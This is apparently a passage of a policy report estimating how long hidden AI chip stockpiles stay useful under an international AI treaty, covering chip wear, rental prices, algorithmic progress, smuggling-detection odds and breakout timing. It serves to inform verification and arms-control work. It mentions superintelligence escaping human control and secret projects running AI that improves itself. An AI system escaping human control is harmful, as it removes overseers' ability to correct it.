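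According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on the estimate, one GB300 has eight times the modeled inference capacity of an H200, which is only one generation older. But in a test with a real AI model, the GB300 ran at about half the speed the calculation predicted, and the article's projected gain for the next generation is only a factor of 2.2. NVIDIA claims that its GB300 system can serve up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, but that is the manufacturer's best case, for one AI model under one set of speed requirements.

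Old chips would therefore be a much bigger handicap for a state that wants to run millions of copies of a model than for one that wants to train a single model and can wait.

Companies' choices also indicate how long a chip stays good enough for the largest training runs. Epoch AI measured the time from each chip design's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest at the time. The median for the V100 and later designs was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Only five designs qualified, so the median could easily shift. The companies switched because they had better chips, which doesn't mean the old ones could no longer do the work.

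### How much power the old chips need

A hider with old chips needs more of them, and more electricity, to do the same work. For example, a cluster with half the capacity of Colossus in March 2025 can perform 10²⁰ operations per second at 16-bit precision. Dividing 10²⁰ by one chip's speed gives the number of chips needed, and multiplying that number by one chip's power gives the power they need together. The table uses the peak speeds and maximum power on Nvidia's data sheets for the server versions of three chips. The speeds exclude the shortcut for sparse data that doubles the advertised speed.

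| Chip | Launched | Peak speed (operations per second) | Maximum power | Chips needed | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 3.12 × 10¹⁴ | 400 W | 320,500 | 128 MW |
| H100 | 2022 | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ | 700 W | 101,100 | 71 MW |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 1,000 W | 44,400 | 44 MW |

The A100s need 2.9 times as much power as the B200s. Over roughly four and a half years, efficiency therefore improved by about 27% a year, somewhat slower than the trend Pilz and colleagues found. In every case, a real site would need more power for cooling, networks and ordinary processors. It would also need more chips, because none of these chips reaches its peak speed in practice.

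A state could afford the extra electricity. The A100 site would use 84 MW more than the B200 site, or about 730 gigawatt-hours over a year of continuous work. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, this would cost $59 million. Replacing the old chips with the same capacity in GB200s, close relatives of the B200, would cost far more, about $1.5 billion for the chips alone on Epoch AI's figures.

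Heat is a bigger problem for someone who wants to stay hidden. Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so the A100 site must remove nearly three times as much heat as a B200 site doing the same work. It also needs a larger building and grid connection. The problem is smaller at smaller sites. The hall of 10,000 H100s from the earlier GPT-4 example needs about 7 MW for its chips. The same work would take 13 MW with A100s and a little over 4 MW with B200s.

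### The dispute over useful life

Investors and accountants have been debating since 2025 how long AI chips remain useful, and most of the numbers people quote come from this debate. It concerns depreciation, the practice of spreading a machine's cost over the years its owner expects to use it.

In his post for Princeton CITP, Mihir Kshirsagar argues that AI chips have a useful life of one to three years, because they wear out and newer chips overtake them, while companies spread their cost over five or six. He supposes that Microsoft spends $40 billion of an $80 billion annual AI budget on computing hardware. Spread over three years, that cost is about $13 billion a year. Spreading it over six years halves the annual amount, which makes the early years look more profitable. Kshirsagar says he is open to correction.

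Fortune reported that the investor Michael Burry called stretched depreciation "one of the most common frauds in the modern era". DSHR's Blog (2025) compares the AI companies with Bitcoin miners, who wrote off their machines over five years although the machines stopped being profitable after about 16 months. For AI chips, it blames Nvidia's release of better chips on a fixed schedule, now every year.

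The large cloud companies have mostly been lengthening their depreciation schedules. Amazon moved from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), which argues that GPUs last considerably longer than critics claim. Amazon later moved to five years and then six. In 2025 it returned to five for some of its servers, citing the pace of AI development, but at about the same time Meta, which owns similar equipment, lengthened its schedule to five and a half years. These schedules also cover ordinary servers, so they aren't specific estimates for AI chips.

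*Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* (MBI Deep Dives, 2025) is by a writer who criticised the longer schedules early that year but later became less concerned. It cites a warning by The Economist that a server life of one or two years could take $2 trillion to $4 trillion off the stock-market value of the big technology companies. With that much money at stake, neither the companies nor the investors who bet against them are neutral sources.

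Nvidia replies to the critics that chips too old to compete in training can still run trained models, and later do general scientific computing. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Kshirsagar argued that there were too few buyers for so many used chips, and that data centres short of power would prefer new ones. He also pointed to falling rental prices. An hour on an H100 once cost more than $8, but on 17 December 2025 it cost $2.10, and an hour on an A100 cost $1.35. He thought the December prices covered little more than running costs.

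Electricity accounts for little of the $2.10 hourly rental price. If an H100 and its share of the server and cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the power costs about 11 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. That leaves about $1.99 an hour, from which the owner also has to pay for the building, staff and network.

Kshirsagar also cites an index on which Blackwell chips are about 25 times as efficient as the older ones. That may be fair for some kinds of inference, but for training, the B200 is only 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, according to data-sheet figures. An argument that H100s are uneconomic at any price therefore doesn't apply to a state that wants to train a model.

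### Rental prices in 2026

Rents rose after Kshirsagar wrote. One-year H100 contracts went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which surveys cloud providers and their customers. In India, customers renewing one-year H100 contracts faced increases of 50% to 70%, a cloud provider's product chief told Mint.

By the autumn, rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100 and 160% for the newer H200, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. Every model the firm tracked rented for 9% to 143% more than it would have if its value had fallen in a straight line to zero over six years. The firm invests in technology companies and took its data from Ornn, so these figures aren't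 independent of Ornn's own claims about chip life.

Another measure, an index of actual transactions, is consistent with the rise. It put the H100 at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53, nearly 30% higher, which is a reason not to compare prices from different indices too closely. A100 prices may become harder to track, because the daily price assessments that S&P Global Energy launched in late 2026 start with the H100.

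Buyers have paid well for old chips because demand has outgrown the supply of new ones. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process, is growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. According to Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, freely downloadable models have also created profitable uses for older GPUs. The scarcity could end quickly if manufacturers caught up or demand fell.

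Comparing peak speeds can understate what an older chip is worth to customers. In December 2025 an A100 rented for 64% as much as an H100, although its peak speed is only 32% as high, so customers were paying twice as much per operation at peak speed for the older chip. Some may have needed its memory more than its speed, or had programs that already worked on it.

### Why a secret programme could use chips for longer

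None of this directly measures how long a secret military programme could use a chip. An accounting life is a forecast that a company makes for its books, and the company can change it without touching the machine, as Amazon did. The chip can keep working after its book value reaches zero. A state that has already paid for its hoard has no reason to care whether the right accounting life is three years or six, though the difference matters greatly to shareholders.

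Market price comes closer to measuring usefulness, but it also reflects other market conditions. The H100 lost most of its rental value between its peak and late 2025 and then recovered part of it, while its speed and power consumption stayed the same. An agreement that restricted chip sales could raise the price of old chips further, because buyers would have fewer alternatives. It could also make unregistered chips almost impossible to sell, though that wouldn't matter to a hider who never meant to sell them.

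For a military programme, chips remain useful until the whole stock can no longer do the job in the time available, with the power, spare parts and staff at hand. How long that takes depends on the job. Ten-year-old chips might be useless for keeping up with the largest companies but still adequate for a training run of a fixed size. A secret programme also has no need to retire a working chip just because a newer one would earn more.

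### Annual rates of wear and obsolescence

For chips in heavy use, the best-supported range for permanent loss is 3% to 9% a year, with 14% as a bad case for a site with no suppliers. Stored chips should lose less than 3% a year, though this estimate is based on physics rather than field data. There is too little evidence for the one-to-three-year lifespan to use it as a rate of wear.

Obsolescence reduces an AI chip's value by about 25% to 40% a year, measured against a new chip for the same money or power. The low end comes from energy efficiency, and the high end from the upper limit of Epoch AI's estimate for performance per dollar. For large-scale inference, the rate in 2025 and 2026 was probably higher. A hoard's share of the world's compute falls faster, by 60% to 70% a year at recent rates, because rivals keep buying more chips as well as better ones.

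## The arithmetic of hoarding, steady buying and breakout

The simple model below illustrates how wear, obsolescence and algorithmic progress jointly affect a hidden stock of chips. It uses round numbers and is not a published result. Let *S* be the hidden stock in H100e, *d* the rate at which its chips wear out, *g* the growth rate of rivals' compute, and *a* the rate of algorithmic progress that reaches the cheater.

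The rates compound continuously, like interest that a bank adds every second. A quantity that doubles in a year grows at a rate of ln 2, or about 0.69, per year, and one that triples grows at ln 3, or about 1.10. When several rates act on the same quantity, they add together.

After *t* years, *S* · exp(−*dt*) of the chips still work, while rivals' compute has grown by a factor of exp(*gt*). The hoard's relative value therefore falls as exp(−(*d* + *g*)*t*). Its absolute value changes as *S* · exp((*a* − *d*)*t*), because better methods get more out of each surviving chip. If *a* is greater than *d*, the hoard becomes more useful every year, even though it can still shrink to almost nothing compared with what rivals have.

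Obsolescence has no symbol of its own. Newer chips hurt the hoarder because they add to rivals' compute, and *g* already includes them.

### How quickly a hoard's share shrinks

Suppose rivals hold 20 million H100e and the cheater hides 50,000, which is 0.25% of their total. If *d* is 0.09, near the top of the range for chips in heavy use, and rivals double their compute every year, the hoard's share halves in ln 2/(0.09 + 0.69), or about 0.9 years. After five years the share is 0.005%, and after ten it is about one part in a million. Recent growth has been faster than yearly doubling. At a factor of 3.3 a year, the share would halve in six and a half months.

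If an agreement freezes rivals' compute, so that they can replace chips that fail but add no more, the cheater's share shrinks only because the hidden chips wear out. The share halves in about 7.7 years, and after ten years the cheater still has 0.1% of what rivals hold. If the agreement banned replacements too, rivals' chips would wear out as fast as the hidden ones and the share would stay at 0.25%.

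Uncertainty about chip lifetimes matters much more in a freeze than in a race. Lowering *d* from 0.09 to 0.03 would lengthen the halving time by less than a month if rivals double yearly, but would raise it from 7.7 to 23 years if rivals are frozen. An inspector estimating how long missed chips will matter should therefore first find out whether the agreement stops rivals from growing.

### What better methods do for the same chips

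If methods improve threefold a year and the cheater gets all the improvements, the hoard can do about 150 times as much after five years as it could when new. Better methods multiply what each chip can do by 3⁵, or 243, and wear leaves 64% of the chips working. The 32,000 survivors could then match what nearly 8 million H100s could have done with the original methods.

This result depends mainly on *a*, and published estimates of *a* differ widely. Most come from comparing how much compute older and newer AI models need to reach the same test score. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that methods shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a factor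 of roughly 3.5 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about 6. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single scale and got estimates higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into a central rate of 0.92, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. The most heavily weighted estimate is based on the falling price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a science test. After subtracting the effect of better hardware, it gives a factor of 3.22 a year (90% confidence interval 1.54 to 6.75).

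A hoard of fixed size may gain much less than these averages suggest, because some methods help only very large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. They tested both at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute.

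Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain from better methods since 2012, or a factor of 2.1 a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which help more as training runs grow. The other innovations together gave a factor of only 2.6. For very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate that methods might have improved only 20-fold over the decade, less than hardware did.

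Tadepalli converts an earlier version of these results into a rate of 0.09 a year for the gains that don't depend on scale. This happens to equal the model's wear rate, so a hoard with no other source of progress would do as much work after five years as on the first day.

This is probably too pessimistic for a hoard of 50,000 H100e. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of modern ones, so their figures for large runs are extrapolations. A hoard this big is also far above the scale at which the transformer became useful, so its owner would benefit from another invention of that kind. But the owner would miss the additional benefit that rivals get by making their runs larger every year.

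| Progress that reaches the cheater | Gain per year | Work the hoard can do after five years (1 = when new) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.64 |
| Gains that don't depend on scale, as Tadepalli converts them | 1.09 | 1 |
| All gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for | 2.1 | 26 |
| Tadepalli's pooled estimate | 2.5 | about 60 |
| Round figure in the example | 3 | about 150 |
| Shared progress found by Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5 | about 330 |
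| Estimate cited in *From AGI to ASI* | 6 | about 5,000 |

The highest rate Barnett cites, 60-fold a year, would multiply the work the hoard could do by almost 500 million in five years. Progress is very unlikely to stay that fast for that long.

### If the methods arrive late or not at all

The cheater also has to get hold of the new methods. If they always reach him two years late, the hoard does 17 times as much after five years instead of 150 times, a ninefold loss. If he gets only half the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, the hoard does about 10 times as much.

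Leading companies publish less than they used to. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Such knowledge now spreads mostly through leaks, employees who change jobs, and other teams making the same discoveries. The advantage from unpublished knowledge can be large. Mertens and colleagues estimate that small, little-known developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as some developers of smaller models to reach the same performance.

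An agreement could also slow research. Barnett thinks some limits on research would probably be necessary if governments wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly, and because few people can advance the field, other governments might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. But a state that refuses inspections of its military data centres may also refuse inspections of its classified research.

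Limits on research could even help a cheater who ignores them. As long as everyone has the same methods, *a* cancels out of the comparison with rivals. If law-abiding states stop research and stop adding compute, while the cheater improves his methods by 30% a year, his hoard's effective share doubles about every four years. He would need good researchers and some compute for experiments. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a shortage of compute makes methods harder to discover as well as to use, since an idea that helps only in large runs can look unimpressive in small ones.

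The cheater might use the hidden chips to run AI systems that do the research. Tadepalli asks when this process could keep accelerating without more chips or people. First, each doubling of the total research to date must at least double AI's efficiency. On Tadepalli's central estimates, it raises efficiency 2.1 times, which is barely enough. Second, the AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli says this figure isn't a probability. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which a hoarder would be short of.

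*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which each better algorithm is useful only with a larger training run. Capabilities would then stop improving soon after compute stopped growing, however good the research. But the paper adds that people with fixed compute might look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If so, past progress would be a poor guide to what a hoarder could achieve, because the companies responsible for that progress had little reason to work within a fixed limit.

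### Why the same progress also helps the leaders

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling training costs, adapting an idea from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which lets the largest investors reach new capabilities first.

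In the model, costs fall because chips become cheaper and algorithms improve. A hoarder who can't buy new chips benefits only from the better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the hoard of 50,000 H100e would need almost six years to match what all the rivals' compute could do at the start. By then, rivals who had the same algorithms and doubled their compute every year could do about 40,000 times as much as the hoard.

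How much the lead matters depends on what the models are for. Pilz and colleagues note that some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leader in that field soon had little room to improve and others caught up. In direct contests, such as financial trading, even a slight lead can be very valuable.

Leaders might also use stronger models for defence, such as finding and fixing software flaws before a weaker model finds them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works everywhere, because in fields such as biotechnology attack may be much easier than defence. As rivals advance, a hoard kept for cyberattacks could therefore lose much of its relative value even while its absolute value rises, but a hoard kept for designing a pathogen might not.

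### Steady buying

A cheater has to keep buying chips to keep up with rivals. Suppose he wants to hold a share *R* of rivals' compute *D*. Each year he must add *d* · *R* · *D* to replace the chips that wear out and *g* · *R* · *D* to match his rivals' growth, for a total yearly inflow of (*d* + *g*) · *R* · *D*.

In the example, *R* · *D* is 50,000 H100e, so he starts buying at a rate of about 39,000 H100e a year. Because rivals double their compute every year, his purchases must double too. By the start of the fifth year he is buying at a rate of more than 600,000 H100e a year.

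He needs fewer chips than that, since each new chip counts for more H100e. If performance per chip keeps rising by a factor of 1.6 a year, the number of chips he buys grows by only 25% a year, from 39,000 to about 96,000 by the beginning of the fifth year. If rivals stop growing, he only has to make up for wear, which takes 4,500 H100e a year. So an agreement that stops rivals from growing also reduces how much a smuggler has to deliver, although tighter control of chip sales may make each delivery harder.

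If each purchase has a probability *p* of discovery and the risks are independent, the chance of *n* purchases all going undetected is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For one purchase a month over five years, *n* is 60, and the chance is about 55% if *p* is 1%, 30% if *p* is 2%, and 5% if *p* is 5%. These values of *p* are assumptions.

The cheater could buy every three months instead, which would cut *n* to 20 and raise his chance to 67%. That helps only if a shipment three times as large is no easier to spot.

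Independence is a strong assumption, because the same people and front companies usually handle many purchases. Suppose 80% of smuggling networks face a detection risk of 0.5% per purchase, and the other 20% have an informant inside and face a risk of 8%. The average risk is still 2%, but the chance of 60 unseen purchases rises to 59%, because most of the risk falls on the networks with informants, which are almost certain to be caught. On the other hand, investigators who catch one shipment may be able to trace earlier ones and may learn what to look for next time. The risk would then rise from one purchase to the next, and the 30% estimate would be too high.

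A hoarder avoids most, but not all, of this exposure. If he faced no risk of discovery when buying the chips and a 2% risk for each year he stored them, he would have a 90% chance of keeping them secret for five years, but by then the chips would be five years old.

### Breakout

The length of the decisive training run is the total operations divided by the product of the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, and utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. For example, a run might need 10²⁷ FLOP, 50 times the estimate for GPT-4, and use H100s at 40% utilisation. The H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

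The run takes 293 days with 100,000 H100s and 29 days with 1 million. If other governments need six months to notice the run, agree on a response and act, the larger cluster finishes in time but the smaller one doesn't. The outcome here depends on the number of chips and the speed of the response. Ageing has little effect, adding only about 11 days to the longer run.

A state would find it very hard to hide a million H100s, so a one-month breakout would probably use declared chips. The agreement can make that harder in advance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limiting how much data can pass in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still run models for users, but it couldn't exchange enough data with other groups to train a large model efficiently. A state that expelled the inspectors would have to undo these limits before training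 such a model, which would give other governments more time.

The 293-day figure applies only to a fixed target, and the target rises each year if the cheater wants to match the largest models of the day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If 10²⁷ FLOP were enough to match them today, a matching run started a year from now would take more than four years on the same 100,000 chips.

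A cheater with a small hoard can reach a fixed target sooner by waiting. With 5,000 H100s, he would need over 16 years for the run if he started at once. With threefold yearly progress, he could wait 2.8 years and then finish the run in about a year with his remaining chips, for a total of under four years. In general, he finishes soonest by starting when the run would take 1/(*a* − *d*) years, which is about one year here. With no progress, he would gain nothing by waiting and would lose chips in the meantime.

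The calculation assumes the cheater can't switch to newer methods in the middle of a run. The calculation also implies that a small hoard can look harmless for years and then become useful quite quickly. Inspectors who estimate the danger from today's methods would miss this.

### Buying before a treaty cuts supply

In an open market, a state has little reason to buy chips years before it needs them. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI found for recent years, a dollar will buy 7.3 times as much compute in five years. If the state bought chips today and ran them for those five years, they would lose 36% of their capacity. By waiting, it would get 11.5 times as much working compute for the same money.

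An agreement can reverse this. Under the regime Barnett analyses, new chips go only to monitored data centres, so a secret programme might be unable to buy any. Old chips with 64% of their capacity left would then be worth having, however obsolete, because the programme could not replace them.

The same figures give a break-even point between these two cases. A state that cares only about how much compute it gets on average should hoard if it sees less than about a 9% chance of being able to buy later at the market price. If it is sure smugglers can supply it, it should hoard only if they will charge more than 11.5 times the market price.

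The break-even point falls sharply if the agreement also stops chips from improving. Five years later, a dollar would buy no more computing power than it does now, and the old chips would have lost value only through wear. Hoarding would then save money whenever smugglers charged more than 1.6 times the market price. Chips wear more slowly in storage than in use, which makes buying early even more attractive.

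Averages may also mislead a state that needs a minimum amount, such as enough for one training run. Having 11 times what it needs in one future doesn't make up for having nothing in another. Such a state might hoard even if it thought the odds of buying later were good.

All this gives states a reason to buy chips between the first serious talk of an agreement and the day it takes effect. The stricter they expect the agreement to be, the stronger the reason. Some governments may not need to buy more. Barnett notes that states may have many AI chips in sensitive military data centres and may refuse to let anyone track them.

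### Model weights do not wear out

A cheater who trains a model early no longer needs most of his chips. For the weights, *d* is zero as long as someone keeps copies. A terabyte of weights, roughly the size of the top open models, fits in the memory of 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. If the 50,000 hidden chips kept failing at the same rate, about 8,300 would still work after 20 years, enough to hold more than 600 copies of such a model.

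Inspectors would struggle to eliminate a model once it had been trained. Barnett explains that ordinary training already puts copies of the weights on many different chips and saves intermediate versions. A government that had deleted a model could hardly prove it, and he calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Inspectors who find the hoarded chips after the training run has ended may therefore be too late.

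The weights still lose relative value as rivals train better models, and their owner can't fully benefit from new training methods without retraining, which takes a large stock of chips. A state that wants one particular capability is therefore better off keeping a trained model, but one that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying chips. A state could also steal a trained model, which would require no chips for training. Pilz and colleagues list rival states among those who might steal an advanced model's weights.

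### The same sum for plutonium

For plutonium-239, *d* is (ln 2)/24,110, or about 0.00003 a year. Better bomb designs might let a state get slightly more out of the same amount of plutonium, but nothing close to threefold more each year, so *a* is close to zero.

| Result | Chips (*d* = 0.09) | Plutonium-239 | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the share to halve if rivals double yearly | 0.9 years | 1.0 years | Rivals' growth |
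| Time for the share to halve if rivals are frozen | 7.7 years | 24,110 years | Wear or decay |
| Absolute value after five years, with no better methods | 64% | 99.99% | Wear or decay |
| Absolute value after five years, with methods improving threefold a year | About 150 times the original | No equivalent | Access to new methods |

If rivals doubled their plutonium every year, a secret stock of it would lose its relative value almost as fast as a stock of chips. Plutonium holds its relative value because no nuclear state expands its holdings nearly that fast. Its durability becomes a significant advantage over chips when rivals aren't adding to their stocks.

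In absolute terms, a hoard of chips can do better than a hoard of plutonium. The chips become more useful whenever *a* is larger than *d*, and most estimates put *a* about ten times higher. Hidden plutonium can at best stay as useful as it was. But the chip hoarder depends on discoveries that other people may not make or may keep to themselves, a risk the plutonium hoarder doesn't take.

The gap between chips and weapons is also smaller for the parts of a nuclear arsenal that need replacing. Tritium, a gas used in boosted warheads, has a half-life of about 12 years, so a hidden, fixed supply would shrink at a rate of 0.056 a year, almost two thirds of the rate of loss for heavily used chips.

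## Estimates and scenarios of secret AI projects under a treaty

A hidden stock of chips quickly becomes a much smaller share of the world's compute if rivals keep adding chips, but its share lasts for years if they stop. Two detailed plans for an AI agreement differ on whether compute should keep growing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants to halt the development of more capable AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario known as Plan A, slows AI development but lets declared compute keep growing. Both groups want to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, because they think it could escape human control. Each has estimated how many chips a cheater could hide.

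### A halt that misses some chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The coalition's inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is a twentieth of the compute probably used to train GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which are free to download, took about four and five times the limit, respectively.

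The limit on chips reinforces the limit on training. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s need 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP, so a small laboratory could experiment freely. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take the same chips five years, but a hoard of 10,000 H100s could finish it in three days.

The coalition would look for existing chips using intelligence agencies, supply-chain records, electricity data and whistleblowers, but it would miss some. In a post answering the objection that states would cheat, a member of MIRI's Technical Governance Team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would go unmonitored, for instance because states hid them before the agreement. The author offers no calculation and admits that nobody knows the real number.

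AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which projected chip production up to the end of 2027, implies a world total of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. The guessed range of 10,000 to 500,000 H100e would then be 0.05% to 2.5% of the world's chips. The 10²⁷ FLOP run in the earlier breakout example would take eight years on 10,000 H100s and two months on 500,000. Inspectors could probably tolerate a hidden project of the smaller size for a while, but one of the larger size would be an emergency.

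MIRI's author expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall because chips burn out with use and inspectors will keep searching, but says the team knows of no good estimates of how long burnout takes. Failure rates from commercial data centres suggest that burnout alone would shrink a hidden stock too slowly to solve the problem. If 9% of the hidden chips failed permanently each year, a stock of 500,000 would take about 41 years to shrink to 10,000. At 14% a year, a pessimistic rate for a site without suppliers, it would take about 26 years. Searches might remove chips faster than failures do, although the chips that survive the first searches are probably the best hidden. For the first decade or two, inspectors would therefore learn more from a better count of the missing chips than from a better estimate of their lifetime.

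### Whether a research ban would let the hoard decay

The draft treaty also bans research that makes AI more capable or more efficient, so hidden chips would gain less from better methods. MIRI's author guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, progress in methods might slow to about a third of its present rate.

A ban that cut progress in AI methods to a third of its present rate would slow the hoard's improvement without stopping it. If methods now improve threefold a year, a third of that rate (on a logarithmic scale) is a factor of 1.44 a year. A hoard that lost 9% of its chips each year but received all the new methods could still do 15 times as much after ten years as when it was new. Chip losses would outweigh progress only if the ban cut progress to less than a tenth of its present rate.

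A ban on the research would leave the hoarder with fewer methods to copy, but the hoarder's own scientists might not need many chips to invent new ones. The post cites early research which found that developers had tested about two thirds of recent innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Some innovations still need checking at large scale. The coalition would prevent cheaters from doing this on monitored chips by comparing the code for any run above 10²² FLOP with a list of approved techniques, but a state with enough hidden chips could do the checking on those.

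Inspectors would understand less and less about what a secret project could achieve as the halt went on. One proposed remedy is a closely supervised "shadow" project, which would try to get as far as it could with only as many chips as a cheater might have. This would measure how quickly new methods raise the value of a fixed hoard of chips, which no one has yet measured. MIRI's author has mixed feelings about the idea because the shadow project might create the AI that the treaty is supposed to prevent.

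### Plan A and its missing chips

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project released on 9 July 2026, is an imagined year-by-year history in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as a call to slow everything down until the world is ready.

Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing but isn't a listed co-author, summarises the scheme in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Companies keep training larger models there, below a capability ceiling that both governments raise together, and must publish their research. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the most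 brilliant people and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Alexander reports that the team expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips, mainly because big data centres are hard to hide. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. The 1.5% of chips that the team expects to miss is a larger share than the secret project holds in the branch of the story in which China cheats. In an online reply about that branch, the project has about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029, or 0.25% of a world total of about 200 million.

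Different dates probably don't explain the gap. For 500,000 H100e to be 1.5% of the world total, that total would have to be only 33 million. At the growth rate in the AI 2027 forecast, the total passed 33 million in 2026, well before the deal in the story.

The two percentages more likely describe different things. In its detailed estimate, the team is 80% confident that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The 0.25% falls within that range and 1.5% is just above it, so 98.5% may be roughly the worst result the team expects from a competent search.

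The Astral Codex Ten summary also applies the 1.5% inconsistently, sometimes to all the world's chips and sometimes to China's. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research group Forethought, uses the scenario's figure of 8% for China's share of the world's compute before the deal. If that share is right, 1.5% of China's chips would be 0.12% of the world's.

The estimates have also changed over time. A reader who objected to the model cited a median of 1.5 million H100e for the secret project, three times the figure in the online reply. A defender of the model said this median did not yet allow for detection. According to the Japanese site Timewell, the team was still correcting the scenario and its supplements in late September 2026. Applying the team's range to 200 million H100e gives a hoard of between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100e.

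These hoards are mostly bigger than the ones in MIRI's guess, but the world would also have about ten times as many chips in 2029. As shares of the world total, the two estimates are close, at 0.05% to 2.5% and 0.1% to 1.4%. Their agreement isn't strong evidence, since neither group had a real case of hidden AI chips on this scale to learn from.

### Why the secret project takes more than a decade

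In the team's model, according to Astral Codex Ten, a secret project with the missing chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves very quickly. This baffled a commenter. In the story, the deal takes full effect only about a year before the leading companies would have built superintelligence, so the commenter asked why the secret project would need ten years to do one year's work.

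Defenders answer that compute drives progress and the secret project has very little of it. About half of the 200 million H100e would be used for AI research, which is 200 times as much compute as the project has. Another reply is that the project has about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal.

According to Forethought, the team estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the same rule works in reverse, a project with a thirtieth of the compute would need about 11 years to do what would otherwise take one. This rough calculation gives a delay similar to that in the team's full model, which is more complicated.

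Another commenter asked whether the team had allowed for chips breaking. He understood that most GPUs fail after about five years of use and couldn't remember seeing this in the supplement on covert projects. In their short explanations of the delay, the defenders mention compute and leaked methods but not wear, so it is unclear whether the model includes it. Leaving it out would be a serious omission. The table below extends the rough check by assuming that the project slows down as its chips fail and are not replaced.

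| Chips lost for good each year | Chips left after ten years | Time to do one year of a leading laboratory's work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11 years |
| 3% | 74% | 12 years |
| 9% | 39% | 19 years |
| 14% | 22% | Never |

In the last row, the hoard runs down before the project can finish. If half the chips failed within five years, as the commenter believed, the annual loss would be about 13%. That rate would also be just enough to stop the project from ever finishing. The commercial evidence points to lower losses. Wear matters so much in this case because the project has to keep the same chips running for more than a decade.

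The table leaves out two things that would help the cheater. He might smuggle in replacement chips, and he could copy any methods the legal projects published, though some of those methods would need far more compute than he had.

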